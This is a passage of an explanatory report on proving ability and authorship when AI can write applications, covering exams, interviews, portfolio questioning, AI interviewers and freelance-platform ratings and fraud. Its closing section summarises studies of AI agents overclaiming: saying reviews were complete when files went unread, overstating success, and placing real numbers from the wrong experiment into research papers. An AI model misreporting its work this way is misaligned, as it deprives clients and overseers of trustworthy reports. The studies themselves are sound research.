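LSAC found that 93% of the domestic candidates who sat the November 2025 test lived within an hour of a test centre and 99.7% within three hours. In a sitting of 26,000 people, about 80 would live more than three hours away and could ask to test at home. Another 1,700 or so would live between one and three hours away and could not. Someone who lives two and three-quarter hours from a centre would face a round trip of five and a half hours, and perhaps a night in a hotel, on top of the $253 fee, and would have to pay for the trip and the test again for each retake.

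LSAC decides whether each accommodation it approves for disabled candidates is better suited to a test centre or to the candidate's home. Centres provide common screen-reading, voice-recognition and magnification software. A candidate who needs a human reader tests at home, since two people talking would disturb the room. This approach seems reasonable for equipment, but it gives less choice to candidates with, for example, severe anxiety or a condition that makes travel exhausting.

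Foreign candidates can lose the most, as the Chinese case shows. An exam body could reduce the burden by paying for travel or renting rooms in places with few candidates, but that would raise the fee for everyone. Kingsley Napley asks whether in-person exams are affordable in the long run, given the cost of centres and invigilators. They probably are for ACCA, since most of its students already take exams in centres.

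### In-person interviews

Employers have a simpler choice, because an interview has no question bank to steal. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company would bring back at least one in-person round to make sure candidates had the fundamentals. That August the Wall Street Journal reported that Cisco and McKinsey had also resumed meeting some candidates in person. A Dallas recruiting firm told the newspaper that the share of its clients asking for in-person interviews had risen from 5% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

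Gartner found a much higher share, with about 72% of recruiting leaders saying they were interviewing in person to combat fraud. Neither figure measures the share of jobs that now require an in-person meeting, because Gartner counted recruiting leaders rather than vacancies and the Dallas figure comes from one firm's clients.

In-person interviews prevent ordinary cheating better than any other check. A programmer with a real degree who relies on a hidden answer tool has to solve the problem unaided on a whiteboard or a company laptop. Meeting in person also defeats deepfakes. A stand-in can still attend, and if the job is remote, the employer may need a second meeting to discover that someone else attended the interview.

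The cost of in-person interviews depends largely on when they happen. If a trip costs $500 and an employer interviews 30 candidates, five of whom reach the final round, bringing in all 30 costs $15,000 and bringing in only the finalists costs $2,500. Most employers will therefore save the in-person interview for the end, as many do with degree checks, and leave the early rounds open to cheating. A local interview at a branch office or in a rented room would cost less than a trip.

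If candidates pay for their own travel, the burden falls on people who live far away, care for children or can't take a day off work. A company that hires remotely to recruit in small towns and abroad loses part of that benefit if it insists on a visit to headquarters. An employer can pay the fare, ask for only one visit and offer another supervised option to anyone who can't travel because of a disability. It should also ask every finalist to come, because asking only those who seem suspicious would repeat the problem of the interviewer who noticed that his candidates' names and faces didn't match.

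### What supervision leaves out

Supervising an exam does not protect the scores from being changed afterwards. In November 2026 prosecutors charged the former head of the office that runs the Arkansas bar exam with 65 counts of tampering with public records. According to *Can the Scores Be Trusted?* (Law School Academic Support Blog, 2026), they allege that between July 2020 and July 2025 some examinees' scores were raised to the pass mark of 270 while others were lowered, and that at least one person who had passed may have been recorded as failing. The charges are unproven. If they are true, some unqualified people became lawyers after sitting the exam under full supervision, and a client who looked up their licences would have found nothing wrong. Keeping a copy of the original scores with a separate organisation would make such changes easier to detect.

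Some buyers of false nursing diplomas passed the NCLEX, which showed that an exam's content matters as much as its security. An exam tests what a person can recall and work out alone within a few hours, on problems somebody else has chosen. A programmer might spend three months on a payroll system whose requirements keep changing, probably using AI tools throughout, so an exam that bans those tools tests a way of working she will seldom use.

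There are still good reasons to ban chatbots from exams. Someone who can't write a correct function unaided may not notice when a chatbot's function is wrong, and a tool that could answer every question would give weak and strong candidates the same mark. But noticing a chatbot's mistakes is also a skill, and an examiner could test it directly by giving candidates a flawed program and the tools they would have in the job. ACCA is already adding AI and data science to its qualification, according to The Decoder.

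Sustained work is harder to test in an exam or interview. An employer could pay finalists for a week's supervised trial, the sort of hard signal that Vaccari's model supports, but few people with a job can take a week off to compete for another. Most employers will have to judge candidates' earlier, unsupervised work and ask them to explain it.

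## Asking applicants to explain and repeat their work

A portfolio is a collection of finished work, such as code, designs, articles or research papers. It used to be fair evidence of authorship, because an applicant who hadn't made the work had to copy it, which a search might expose, or pay somebody capable of making it. A chatbot can now produce an original program or essay in minutes, leaving no source for a search to find and no accomplice who could expose the applicant. Even excellent work may therefore be almost no evidence about the person who submitted it.

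An employer can question applicants about the work they submit. Someone who made a piece should be able to explain the choices behind it, change it on request, and make something similar while being watched. Explaining and changing the piece are mainly evidence that the applicant made it, while making something similar is evidence of ability, even if someone else made the original.

### A tennis club's booking system

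Suppose a programmer's portfolio contains a booking system for a tennis club, in which members reserve courts by the hour. The program checks that a court is free and then saves the booking in a database. A rule in the database also rejects any booking with the same court and starting time as an existing one.

The interviewer first asks why the database needs that rule when the program has already checked that the court is free. The rule is needed because two members may press the button at almost the same moment. Both checks find the court free because the program hasn't saved either booking yet, and without the rule it would save both. An applicant who borrowed the code might reply that the rule prevents double bookings, which is true but doesn't explain how one could happen.

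Next, the interviewer asks the programmer to let members book 90 minutes at a time. The old rule compares only starting times, so it would accept one booking from 10:00 to 11:30 and another from 11:00 to 12:30 on the same court. The programmer has to notice this and write a check for overlap, in which two bookings clash if each starts before the other ends.

Finally, the interviewer hands over a company laptop and asks the applicant to write a small program that sells the last seats for a concert. The subject is new, but the program poses the same difficulty as the booking system, because two buyers may want the last seat at once. An applicant who understood that system should recognise the problem.

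The question about the rule is the easiest to prepare for, because a borrower can ask a chatbot to explain the code the night before. It can also be hard for an honest programmer who wrote the code two years ago. Letting every candidate reread their code for an hour beforehand would help forgetful authors and give borrowers little advantage, since they could already have studied it at home. The other two tasks are harder to prepare for, but a chatbot could do both within seconds, so they work only if the candidate can't consult one. They would fail over a video call if the candidate used a hidden answer tool.

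If the programmer struggles to explain the code in her portfolio but then writes a good concert program, she can probably do the job, though the employer has reason to ask who else worked on the portfolio. If she explains the booking system fluently but can't begin the concert program, she may have borrowed the code or she may have frozen, so giving her another short task would be fairer than guessing.

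The same approach suits other kinds of work. A designer can rework a poster for a phone screen and say what she would drop, and a journalist can cut an 800-word article to 300 words and defend the cuts. An applicant can't repeat a three-month research project in an hour, so the interviewer has to rely on questions, such as which result would have changed the conclusion.

There seems to be no study of how often such questions catch a borrowed portfolio, or how often they trip up a real author.

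### Drafts and version histories

An employer or university can also ask for process evidence, meaning drafts, sketches, notes and records of earlier versions. Programmers usually keep these records with Git, software that stores each version of a project with an author, a date and a short description. Git takes the name and date from the programmer's own machine, so an applicant can split someone else's finished program into 200 small steps and date them to evenings over several months. A chatbot can plan the steps, add a few mistakes to correct later, and write the descriptions.

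An online word processor stores a document's version history on the provider's servers, which makes the history hard to backdate. But an applicant can retype a chatbot's essay by hand, or use software that types it in at human speed with pauses and corrections. Image generators can produce rough sketches for an already finished picture.

Spence's theory explains why this evidence has weakened. An author produces a history simply by doing the work, while a faker used to need many hours to invent one and now needs a few minutes. A strict demand for drafts would also penalise honest people who threw theirs away, tidied up their records before publishing, or whose earlier versions belong to a former employer.

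Records that other people hold are better evidence. If the programmer contributed to a public software project run by strangers, its website shows when each contribution arrived, and its maintainers may have questioned her and demanded changes over several weeks. She could still have used a chatbot to answer their questions. Fraudsters could also set up their own project with invented contributors, so the employer should check that the project has real users.

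An interviewer can also draw questions from a history. If the records show that the programmer added a payment feature in March and removed it in April, the interviewer can ask why. A false reason is easy to invent but harder to keep consistent with the code through several follow-up questions.

### Caltech, Penn and the British personal statement

Caltech tried oral questioning on a larger scale in autumn 2025. Early applicants who submitted research projects uploaded them to VIVA, a tool from the interviewing company InitialView. The software wrote questions about each project, an AI voice asked them, and the student answered on video without preparation. UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026) quotes a newspaper report that likened the exchange to a dissertation defence. Roughly 10% of those early applicants went through it, according to the Los Angeles Times.

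Faculty and admissions officers then reviewed the recordings. The admissions director, Ashley Pallie, told Fortune (2025) that the question was "Can you claim this research intellectually?" Faculty are well placed to judge that, since an admissions officer may not recognise an evasive answer about chemistry. Caltech's usual procedure also involves faculty. According to its *How We Review*, two admissions officers read each application first and send the most competitive ones to faculty.

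The interview tests only how well a student can explain the work. Someone who did little of it in a professor's laboratory might explain it well if taught well, and someone who did all of it might speak hesitantly on camera. A student interviewed at home could also get help off camera. InitialView presents spontaneous answers as proof of mastery, but it sells the tool, and there seem to be no public figures on how many students failed to explain their research.

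Caltech has a different test for essays. Applicants should ask themselves whether it would be ethical for a trusted adult to do what they want a chatbot to do. Nobody else can see what help an applicant received, but the University of Pennsylvania's test is based on what the applicant can do now. In *Integrity and AI Use in the Admissions Process*, Penn Admissions tells applicants that a piece of writing isn't ready to submit if they couldn't explain in conversation how they arrived at it, or discuss it in their own words. The same standard applies to the whole application. Penn published the guidance in early August 2026 for the 2026–27 admissions cycle, according to Shimabukuro (2026).

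Penn allows applicants to use AI to organise their thoughts or check their grammar, but not to submit AI-generated responses. A student who memorised a chatbot's essay and the reasons for each paragraph could pass the conversation and still have broken the rule. Penn also doesn't promise to question every applicant, so most will apply the test to themselves. Unlike Caltech, Penn limits its own use of AI to administrative work, such as checking that an application is complete, and staff confirm each result.

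For students entering university from autumn 2026, Britain's admissions service, UCAS, replaced the free-form personal statement with three questions: why the applicant wants to study the subject, how their studies have prepared them, and what else they have done to prepare. The overall limit is still 4,000 characters. UCAS mainly wanted to help applicants who get little advice on how to structure an essay. The change does almost nothing to establish authorship, since a chatbot can answer the questions just as easily. It does make applications easier to compare, and tutors who hold interviews can go straight to the experience an applicant describes.

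### How well interviews and work samples predict performance

Psychologists judge a selection method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later performance at work, usually as rated by a supervisor. A validity of 0 means the scores don't predict performance at all, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

The people an employer has hired usually vary less than its applicants did, which can make a good test look weak. Researchers used to compensate by raising their estimates of the correlation between test scores and job performance. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that these corrections were too large. About 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, who had almost never been hired on the basis of the test, so there was little to correct. The estimate for work samples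 fell from 0.54 to 0.33. Critics think the new estimates are too low for some methods, particularly tests of general mental ability.

The table gives the estimates from the same team's follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). The third column shows how often an employer who picks the higher-scoring of two candidates would get the better worker. It is calculated from the second column, assuming that scores and performance both follow bell curves.

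| Method | Validity | Chance of picking the better of two | Gap between average White and Black scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 63% | 0.54 |
| Work sample test | 0.33 | 61% | 0.67 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% | 0.32 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 52% | 0.49 |

Even the best method is far from reliable, so an employer would do well to combine several. Validity also varies between workplaces, which an average doesn't show. In about a tenth of settings, the validity of structured interviews is below 0.18, and that of unstructured interviews is about zero or lower.

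In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers with the same guide. Questions about portfolios can't be identical, because the portfolios differ, but an interviewer could ask everyone for one explanation, one change and one new task, and score each on a fixed scale. That ought to preserve much of the benefit of a structured interview, but Sackett and colleagues didn't test this format.

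The figure for work samples comes from tests that candidates take, so it shouldn't be applied to a portfolio that the applicant chose and made unsupervised. Work samples are also of little use for entry-level jobs where people learn the skills after being hired, and they can exclude many Black applicants. If half the White applicants passed, a gap of 0.67 standard deviations on a work sample would mean that about 25% of Black applicants passed, compared with about 41% for a structured interview.

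### When an AI asks the questions

Employers are already spending more time talking to applicants. Greenhouse surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, and 57% had added another human interview, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). That 57% may not be a share of everyone surveyed. *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) gives 49% for Britain and Ireland, but only of the 90% of employers who had changed their process because of fake or AI-generated applications, which is about 44% of all employers there. The extra interview also slows hiring, according to Employment Practices Solutions.

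An extra interview late in the process doesn't help applicants the employer has already rejected. Greenhouse says only three in 100 applications reach an interview. A recruiter who gave 1,000 applicants 15 minutes each would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. Greenhouse proposes letting an AI hold the first conversation, and 52% of the employers it surveyed already use structured AI interviews. Greenhouse promotes such interviews, so its figures on their benefits, such as the 40% of users who found strong candidates they would have missed, need independent confirmation.

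The best independent evidence comes from the Philippines, where Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company that hires entry-level customer service staff for large firms. The company received 70,884 applications for 48 job postings. The economists randomly assigned applicants who passed an initial screening to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer, or a choice between the two. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI, and it followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants in all three groups then took a test of language and analytical skills, and a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and made the decision. The main comparison, between the human and AI groups, covers 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring systems.

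In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70% in the human group, a difference of about ten people in every thousand. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

The AI covered more of the required topics on average, and 42% of its interviews met the researchers' standard for completeness, compared with 39% of the recruiters' own. Its consistent questioning may have given recruiters better evidence, but they may also have marked more generously, since they gave fewer low scores and more middling ones to people the AI had interviewed. Generosity alone should have produced worse extra hires, but among people who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to be in the job a month later. Jabarian and Henkel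 declared no conflicts of interest during the study, though Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company afterwards.

This is good evidence that an AI can conduct a routine interview. It is weaker evidence about portfolios, because the questions covered eligibility, career goals, experience and education, and staying for a month is a low standard for a software engineer. The study also didn't measure cheating. An applicant alone at home could have a chatbot answer the AI interviewer, and recruiters would save much less time if they had to watch every recording to catch this.

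In the study, 78% of applicants offered a choice picked the AI interviewer, and they had lower test scores on average than those who picked a person. Applicants found the AI less natural to talk to, but 3.30% reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% for human interviewers. About 5% of interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical problems. In Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview*, 46% of job seekers wanted the option of a human interviewer. An employer can offer that cheaply if most people will choose the AI anyway.

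### Unpaid trial tasks

A take-home task takes up little of the employer's time. If 40 applicants each spend four hours on one, they do 160 hours of unpaid work, while the employer might spend ten hours reading the results. Someone who applied for 20 such jobs would spend two working weeks on the tasks. People who care for children or hold two jobs may have to drop out.

Chatbots have made this arrangement worse. If the rules forbid AI, an honest candidate spends four hours on a task that a dishonest one finishes in ten minutes. Spence's signals worked because they took more effort for weak candidates, but here the honest candidates have to do more work.

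Questions about existing work avoid much of the problem, because the applicant has already done the work. But some good candidates have nothing to show. A programmer who spent ten years on a bank's payroll system can't publish the code. The employer could give her a short program she hasn't seen, allow her time to read it, and ask her to explain and change it.

If a new task is necessary, a 45-minute task in the interview is fairer than an evening of work at home, partly because the employer spends that time too and so has a reason to invite fewer people. Employers who need a longer trial should keep it for finalists and pay them. They should not set a problem the company needs to solve. If the company uses the answer, the candidate has worked for it and may be owed wages.

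*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns that interviews can reward a communication style unrelated to the job. A candidate who stammers or is working in a second language may explain code better in writing than by speaking under pressure. An interviewer can type the questions and have the candidate type the answers in the same room, which keeps the test secure without also testing speech.

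### Tests that allow AI

If the job involves using a chatbot every day, the employer can put the same AI tool on every test laptop, so that nobody gains from paying for a better one. The employer can then watch how each candidate works. One might accept the tool's first answer, while another tests that answer on difficult cases and finds the fault.

AI tools also change what applicants claim when they claim authorship. A programmer who built the tennis club's system with an AI tool claims that she chose the design, checked the result and takes responsibility for it, not that she typed every line. If she says so openly, the interviewer can still ask why the database has its rule and what 90-minute bookings would break. Her answers are evidence of whether she understood what the tool produced.

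The task has to leave something for the candidate to do, and an employer can check this by giving it to a chatbot first. A suitable task might be a customer's email in which overtime starts after 40 hours in one paragraph and 37.5 in another, so that the candidate has to notice the contradiction and ask which is right. A good chatbot may notice it too, and newer ones will notice more, so the employer should repeat the check whenever the chatbot changes.

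## Ratings and work histories on freelance platforms

Questioning a freelancer about past work for an hour makes little sense for a $100 job. Clients on freelance platforms can instead check the platform's record of the freelancer's earlier jobs, including what clients paid and how they rated the work. Reviews are harder to fake than profiles and portfolios, which freelancers put together themselves.

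### What goes into a score

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) describes how one large platform scored freelancers on their finished jobs. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) identifies the platform as oDesk, which later became Upwork. When a contract ended, the client rated the freelancer from 1 to 5 on six points. Skills and quality of work each counted for 20%, and availability, punctuality, communication and cooperation for 15% each. The freelancer's score was an average over all finished jobs, weighted towards those that paid more. The profile gave most prominence to the last six months.

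Freelancers and clients rate each other, which could lead to retaliatory reviews. To prevent this, the platform gave both sides 14 days to write a review and published the two together. If only one side had written a review by the deadline, the platform published it alone. Nearly 82% of clients left a rating.

### Buying a good review

A false review is harder to produce than a false portfolio. The freelancer needs an accomplice or a second account to act as the client, a means of payment, and money to send through the platform, which keeps a share.

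Suppose a programmer's only rating is three stars for a $5,000 job, and the platform takes 10% of each payment. She sets up twenty fake client accounts that each pay her $10 and give her five stars, which costs her $20 in commission. The simple average of her 21 ratings would be 4.9, but an average weighted by the value of each job would be 3.08. To raise the weighted average to 4.5, she would have to send a total of $15,000 in fake payments through the platform and lose $1,500 of it in commission.

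Weighting ratings is less effective against a freelancer who has no bad ratings to offset. Two friends who pay her $50 each can give her a perfect score at a net cost of $10. However, fake clients leave traces that a fake portfolio doesn't, such as a shared bank card or device. In their July 2026 alert, the governments tell platforms to look for users who review themselves.

Sellers on other platforms also manipulate reviews. *Reputation dependent pricing strategy* (2021), a study of a Chinese marketplace, describes sellers who use bots or fake buyers to leave praise after sham transactions. Others threaten real customers to make them delete bad reviews. Linking reviews to payments does not prevent these threats, because the customer and the purchase are both genuine.

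### Renting someone else's record

It can be easier to use someone else's good work history than to fake one. From 2021, customers of Oleksandr Didenko's website for stolen identities, Upworksell.com, used the identities to get work on freelance platforms based in California and Pennsylvania, according to the Justice Department, which seized the site in May 2024. If a worker takes over an established account, its old reviews come from real clients who paid for real work, so the platform has to check who is using the account because checking the reviews would not reveal the takeover.

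Upwork may ask for identification when someone joins, applies for a U.S.-only job, or triggers a check for a possible mismatch. It repeats some checks periodically. The name on the document must match the freelancer's tax details and payment account, so someone renting an account usually needs the owner's help to collect the money. According to Upwork's *Troubleshoot Video Verification*, staff may also compare the freelancer's face with the document on a video call.

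Freelancers have seven days to respond to a verification request, and anyone who misses the deadline can't apply for work or withdraw earnings until they verify. Seven days is long enough for someone renting an account to ask its owner to take the call. A shorter deadline would catch more renters but also more people who are ill or travelling.

Fiverr, an Israeli platform where freelancers mostly sell set services called gigs, forbids members to share personal details that others could use to open accounts. Its *Our Community Standards* also ban AI-generated pictures or video made to impersonate someone while creating or verifying an account. Freelancers who trade as businesses must pass a fuller check, or clients in the European Union won't see them, according to Fiverr's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Overview*. Because this check applies only to freelancers who declare themselves businesses,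 dishonest ones have a reason to call their work a sideline. Since 29 April 2026, Smartcat, a marketplace for translators, has required every new freelancer who wants to appear in its search results to pass a document check and a face scan.

The published enforcement figures are hard to interpret. Upwork (2026) reports that proposals from "bad-actor" freelancers fell by 82% in 2025 and that the number of freelancers with a verified identity rose by 22%. It gives no counts for either, and the 82% covers only the bad actors it recognised. Upwork also granted 32,980 (30%) of the 110,487 appeals it received against suspensions. People who were rightly suspended probably appeal less often than those who weren't, so the share of all suspensions that were wrong is likely to be below 30%. The median appeal took eight hours.

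Fiverr's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report* covers the European Union from mid-February to December 2024. In that time Fiverr blocked 845,361 users for "account violations" and rejected 1,179 gigs over fake documents. Staff handled all of the fake-document cases manually. The report doesn't define "account violations", so the larger figure may include spammers and people with duplicate accounts as well as impostors.

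### Five stars for nearly everyone

On the platform that Filippas and colleagues studied, the average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect five rose from 33% to 85%. To test whether the work had improved or clients had become less strict, the researchers compared these public ratings with private ones, which clients had less reason to inflate because nobody else would see them. Over the ten months when the platform collected both, public ratings rose while private ratings of the same jobs fell.

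The researchers also trained a model on early reviews to predict star ratings from clients' written comments. When they applied it to later reviews, they found that the comments had become more positive, but much less so than the star ratings. They attribute more than half of the six-year rise in ratings to inflation. Clients who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

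Clients know that a freelancer can lose work over a bad rating. On one platform, 28.4% of clients who said privately that they would definitely not hire the person again gave at least four stars in public. As low ratings become rarer, each one does more harm, so the next client is even more reluctant to leave one. The platform later began showing future clients an average of the private ratings, grouped so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given which. The private ratings started to rise immediately, although written comments barely changed. Those clients had little reason to fear revenge, so many probably gave higher ratings out of kindness.

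An invented example shows how rating inflation makes five-star ratings less useful. One freelancer in five does poor work. At first, good freelancers get five stars on 40% of their jobs and poor ones on 5%, so 33% of all jobs get five stars, and only 3% of those ratings go to poor freelancers. Later, good freelancers get five stars on 90% of their jobs and poor ones on 65%, so 85% of all jobs get five stars. Poor freelancers now receive 15% of the five-star ratings, close to the 20% expected if a client chose at random. Lower ratings become more informative, because the chance that one belongs to a poor freelancer rises from 28% to 47%.

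Asking clients a different question may make ratings more informative. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* reports a live test on a large online labour market, in which clients answered an extra question by choosing a phrase from a mostly positive scale. Their answers distinguished good freelancers from bad ones better than the usual ratings did, and did not inflate during the test. But clients had also been candid in the private ratings until those ratings affected freelancers' prospects. Upwork says customers often found its scores, reviews and badges hard to interpret, and it is rebuilding the system in 2026 around "measurable performance".

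### What a good record is worth

Inflated ratings can still be useful in large numbers. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions it could predict a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. Similarly, in the invented example, a client who trusted only freelancers with at least 20 five-star ratings out of 25 would judge about 96% of freelancers correctly, provided the ratings were genuine and independent.

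Few freelancers collect 25 ratings quickly. The Upwork workers in Siddiq and Zhang's study averaged 2.17 contracts a quarter, so an average worker would need almost three years. In more than half of the quarters, a worker had no contracts. Freelance jobs also vary more than eBay sales, so 25 five-star ratings for logos are weak evidence that someone can build a payroll system.

Galdin and Silbert found that visible characteristics, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability on Freelancer.com. This does not necessarily mean that ratings are nearly worthless, because they inferred ability from effort on proposals, not from finished work. Ratings also can't explain much of the difference between freelancers if almost all of them have high scores.

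Clients' behaviour suggests that reputation has some value. Siddiq and Zhang cite a study by Kokkodis and Ransbotham (2023), which found that clients first try cheaper freelancers with weaker reputations and move to more reputable ones after jobs go badly. A long record therefore seems most useful for avoiding people who don't deliver. To choose among the many who do, a client needs other evidence, such as a small paid trial.

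### Rules on AI-written proposals and portfolios

Upwork and Freelancer.com both permit AI-written proposals. Upwork's *Trust and Safety AI Update* (2023) allowed workers to use generative AI to look for work unless the client restricted it. According to Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global ToS*, later terms did not ban AI but forbid workers to pass off AI-generated content as their own. Cui and colleagues note that Freelancer.com offered its own writing tool to eligible workers at no extra charge.

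Upwork is also testing a feature that lets invited users connect an AI agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks for them. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, the agent may draft a proposal, but the user must confirm it before it is sent, and the agent's messages must be labelled. Only the user can agree to a contract or move money. A freelancer who pastes in a chatbot's text presumably adds no label, so a client can't assume that an unlabelled proposal is human work.

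Fiverr's guidelines focus on the finished work. They hold freelancers accountable for whatever they deliver, reject generic or unmodified AI output, and require freelancers to honour a client's request for work without AI. Fiverr expects freelancers and clients to settle this before or at the start of the order. Fiverr's *Impact Report* adds a ban on all deepfakes and on using AI to make fraudulent materials. Under these rules, a designer who sells AI-made posters could presumably show some in her portfolio but couldn't present them as hand-drawn. Fiverr receives only the finished picture, so it may learn of the deception only when a client complains.

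### A price on each application

Upwork charges freelancers for most applications. They pay in tokens called Connects, which cost $0.15 each, according to Upwork's *About Connects*. The number needed depends on factors such as the job's size and demand, and freelancers can bid extra for a more prominent position. Replying to a client's invitation costs no Connects.

An application fee restores some of the information that proposals lost when freelancers began writing them with chatbots. *Signal to noise in matching markets* (Weinberg and Zou, 2016) shows in a model that an application is stronger evidence of the applicant's preferences when applying takes more money or effort, and that making it easier to apply can leave both sides worse off. Unlike Spence's signals, an application fee is the same for everyone, so it works only if suitable applicants expect to gain more from applying than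 unsuitable ones.

Suppose a job would bring the winner $100 after costs, and applying takes 10 Connects, or $1.50.

| Applicant | Chance of winning | Expected gain before the fee | Expected gain after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable, with good reviews | 5% | $5.00 | $3.50 |
| Unsuitable | 0.5% | $0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Suitable, with no reviews | 1% | $1.00 | −$0.50 |

If applications were free, all three would apply. With the fee, only the first has a reason to apply, so the client receives fewer but, on average, better proposals.

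An application fee would do little to stop fraud aimed at well-paid jobs. The North Korean group that Nisos watched sent about 2,200 applications for each job offer. At $1.50 per application, each offer would have cost the group about $3,300, while the schemes that American prosecutors have described took in more than $40,000 per company on average. For $100 jobs, the same fee would make such fraud unprofitable.

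The third applicant in the table is as suitable as the first, but clients can't tell because a careful proposal no longer sets her apart. At a 1% chance per application, she would spend $150 on average to win her first $100 job. That could still be a sensible investment, because if the first review added $60 to her later earnings, each $1.50 application would be worth $1.60 to her on average. But she would need the $150 up front, which can be a large sum for someone in a low-wage country.

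*The separation of market and price in some free competitions* (2021), which proposes fees for job applications, argues that poor candidates will save or borrow to apply for the jobs that suit them best, and will give up only the applications that had almost no chance. That may be true of candidates whose suitability employers can see, but newcomers have little chance even at jobs that suit them, because employers can't yet see that they are suitable.

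Some of Upwork's rules make this harder. Certain new freelancers must buy Connects or subscribe before they can send any proposal, even in reply to an invitation. An optional identity badge costs 35 Connects ($5.25). Upwork's report on 2025 describes early verification as a way for newcomers to show a sign of trust "from day one", but according to its help page, the badge appears only after the freelancer accepts a first contract, so it can't help them win that contract.

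Freelancers can also lose money on jobs that nobody intends to fill. Under a policy it developed in 2025, Upwork warns clients who repeatedly close jobs without hiring. If they continue, Upwork blocks them and refunds the Connects that freelancers spent on those clients' open jobs.

A few free applications each month would help newcomers get started while keeping mass applications expensive. Someone with fifty accounts could claim the allowance fifty times, so the platform would have to limit it to people who have passed an identity check.

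## What AI agents report about their own work

AI agents now do some of the paid work that clients used to give to freelancers, such as fixing software and writing reports. Clients can read earlier clients' reviews of a freelancer, but with an agent they usually have to rely on its own report that the work is finished and on test scores that the model's developer chose to publish, neither of which is independent.

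### Files left unread

Overclaiming means that an agent reports doing, checking or finishing something that it did not. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having agents built on twelve AI models review folders of files. One task was to look for security flaws in the code of a billing service, and another was to check a set of mathematical proofs. Each folder was small enough for the model to take in all at once. The researchers recorded everything that reached the model, so they could compare its final report with what it had read.

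A file counted as read if the model saw even one line that appeared nowhere else in the folder. Even by that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). The final report claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs (52.8%) and did not mention the gap in another 213 (27.5%). Only 152 reports disclosed it. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report of either kind ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no more likely to disclose a gap.

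The researchers had planted one to four defects in each folder. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file. Agents that disclosed a gap missed even more (77%), but their clients at least knew that the review was unfinished. Requiring agents to share the work with helper agents led to more complete reviews, but at least 83% of each model's remaining incomplete reviews hid the gap.

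These rates don't apply to all agent work. The test used only five tasks, and the researchers made the folders large and scattered the evidence because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. Newer models have come out since, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two of the company's own tests they failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

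### What users catch

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines real conversations in which a programmer challenged a claim in an agent's report and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 such claims they classified, 235 (69.3%) overstated how far the work had succeeded. One agent combined two versions of a program, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong place, so the person waiting for the change never received it.

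Overstated success made up 69.3% of the false claims that users caught, not 69.3% of all agent reports. It probably makes up a smaller share of all false claims, because a user soon finds out that a program still crashes but may never learn that the agent gave the wrong reason for the crash.

Yang and colleagues checked a separate sample of 435 work reports against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). Of these, 57 contained three or more. This standard is broader than the one in the file-review study because it also counts claims that go beyond the evidence but may be true.

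*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about agents for cases where an agent had not done a task as its user expected. It found 6,623 such cases, and in 679 of them (10.3%) the user complained that the agent had misreported its own actions. Users complained more often about agents that kept running without making progress (15.4%) or ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%).

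Mittal and colleagues say the Reddit figures don't show how common each failure is, because people post about whatever annoys or surprises them. The 73 experienced users they surveyed thought the most serious kinds of failure were the hardest to notice. Readers don't complain about false reports that fool them completely, so the 10.3% leaves those out.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

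Some agents carry out whole research projects and write papers about them. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from a public test in which nine agents each tackled fifteen open research problems. An AI judge had found that only 21 of the 135 papers met its standard for research integrity. To check whether the agents had invented results, the study traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files.

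Of these 256 numbers, 211 were results and 45 were settings or other figures. Among the results, 158 came from the experiment the paper described and six appeared nowhere in the files. The other 47 were real values from a different experiment, measure or run. One paper, for example, credited the agent's new method with a score that belonged to the older method it was supposed to beat. These counts don't show how often agents get numbers wrong, because the sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic check had already traced.

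Misplaced numbers are hard to catch because they appear in the agent's files. A simple search of those files for each value accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. A dishonest researcher who copied a figure from the wrong column would pass the same search.

### A false report need not be a lie

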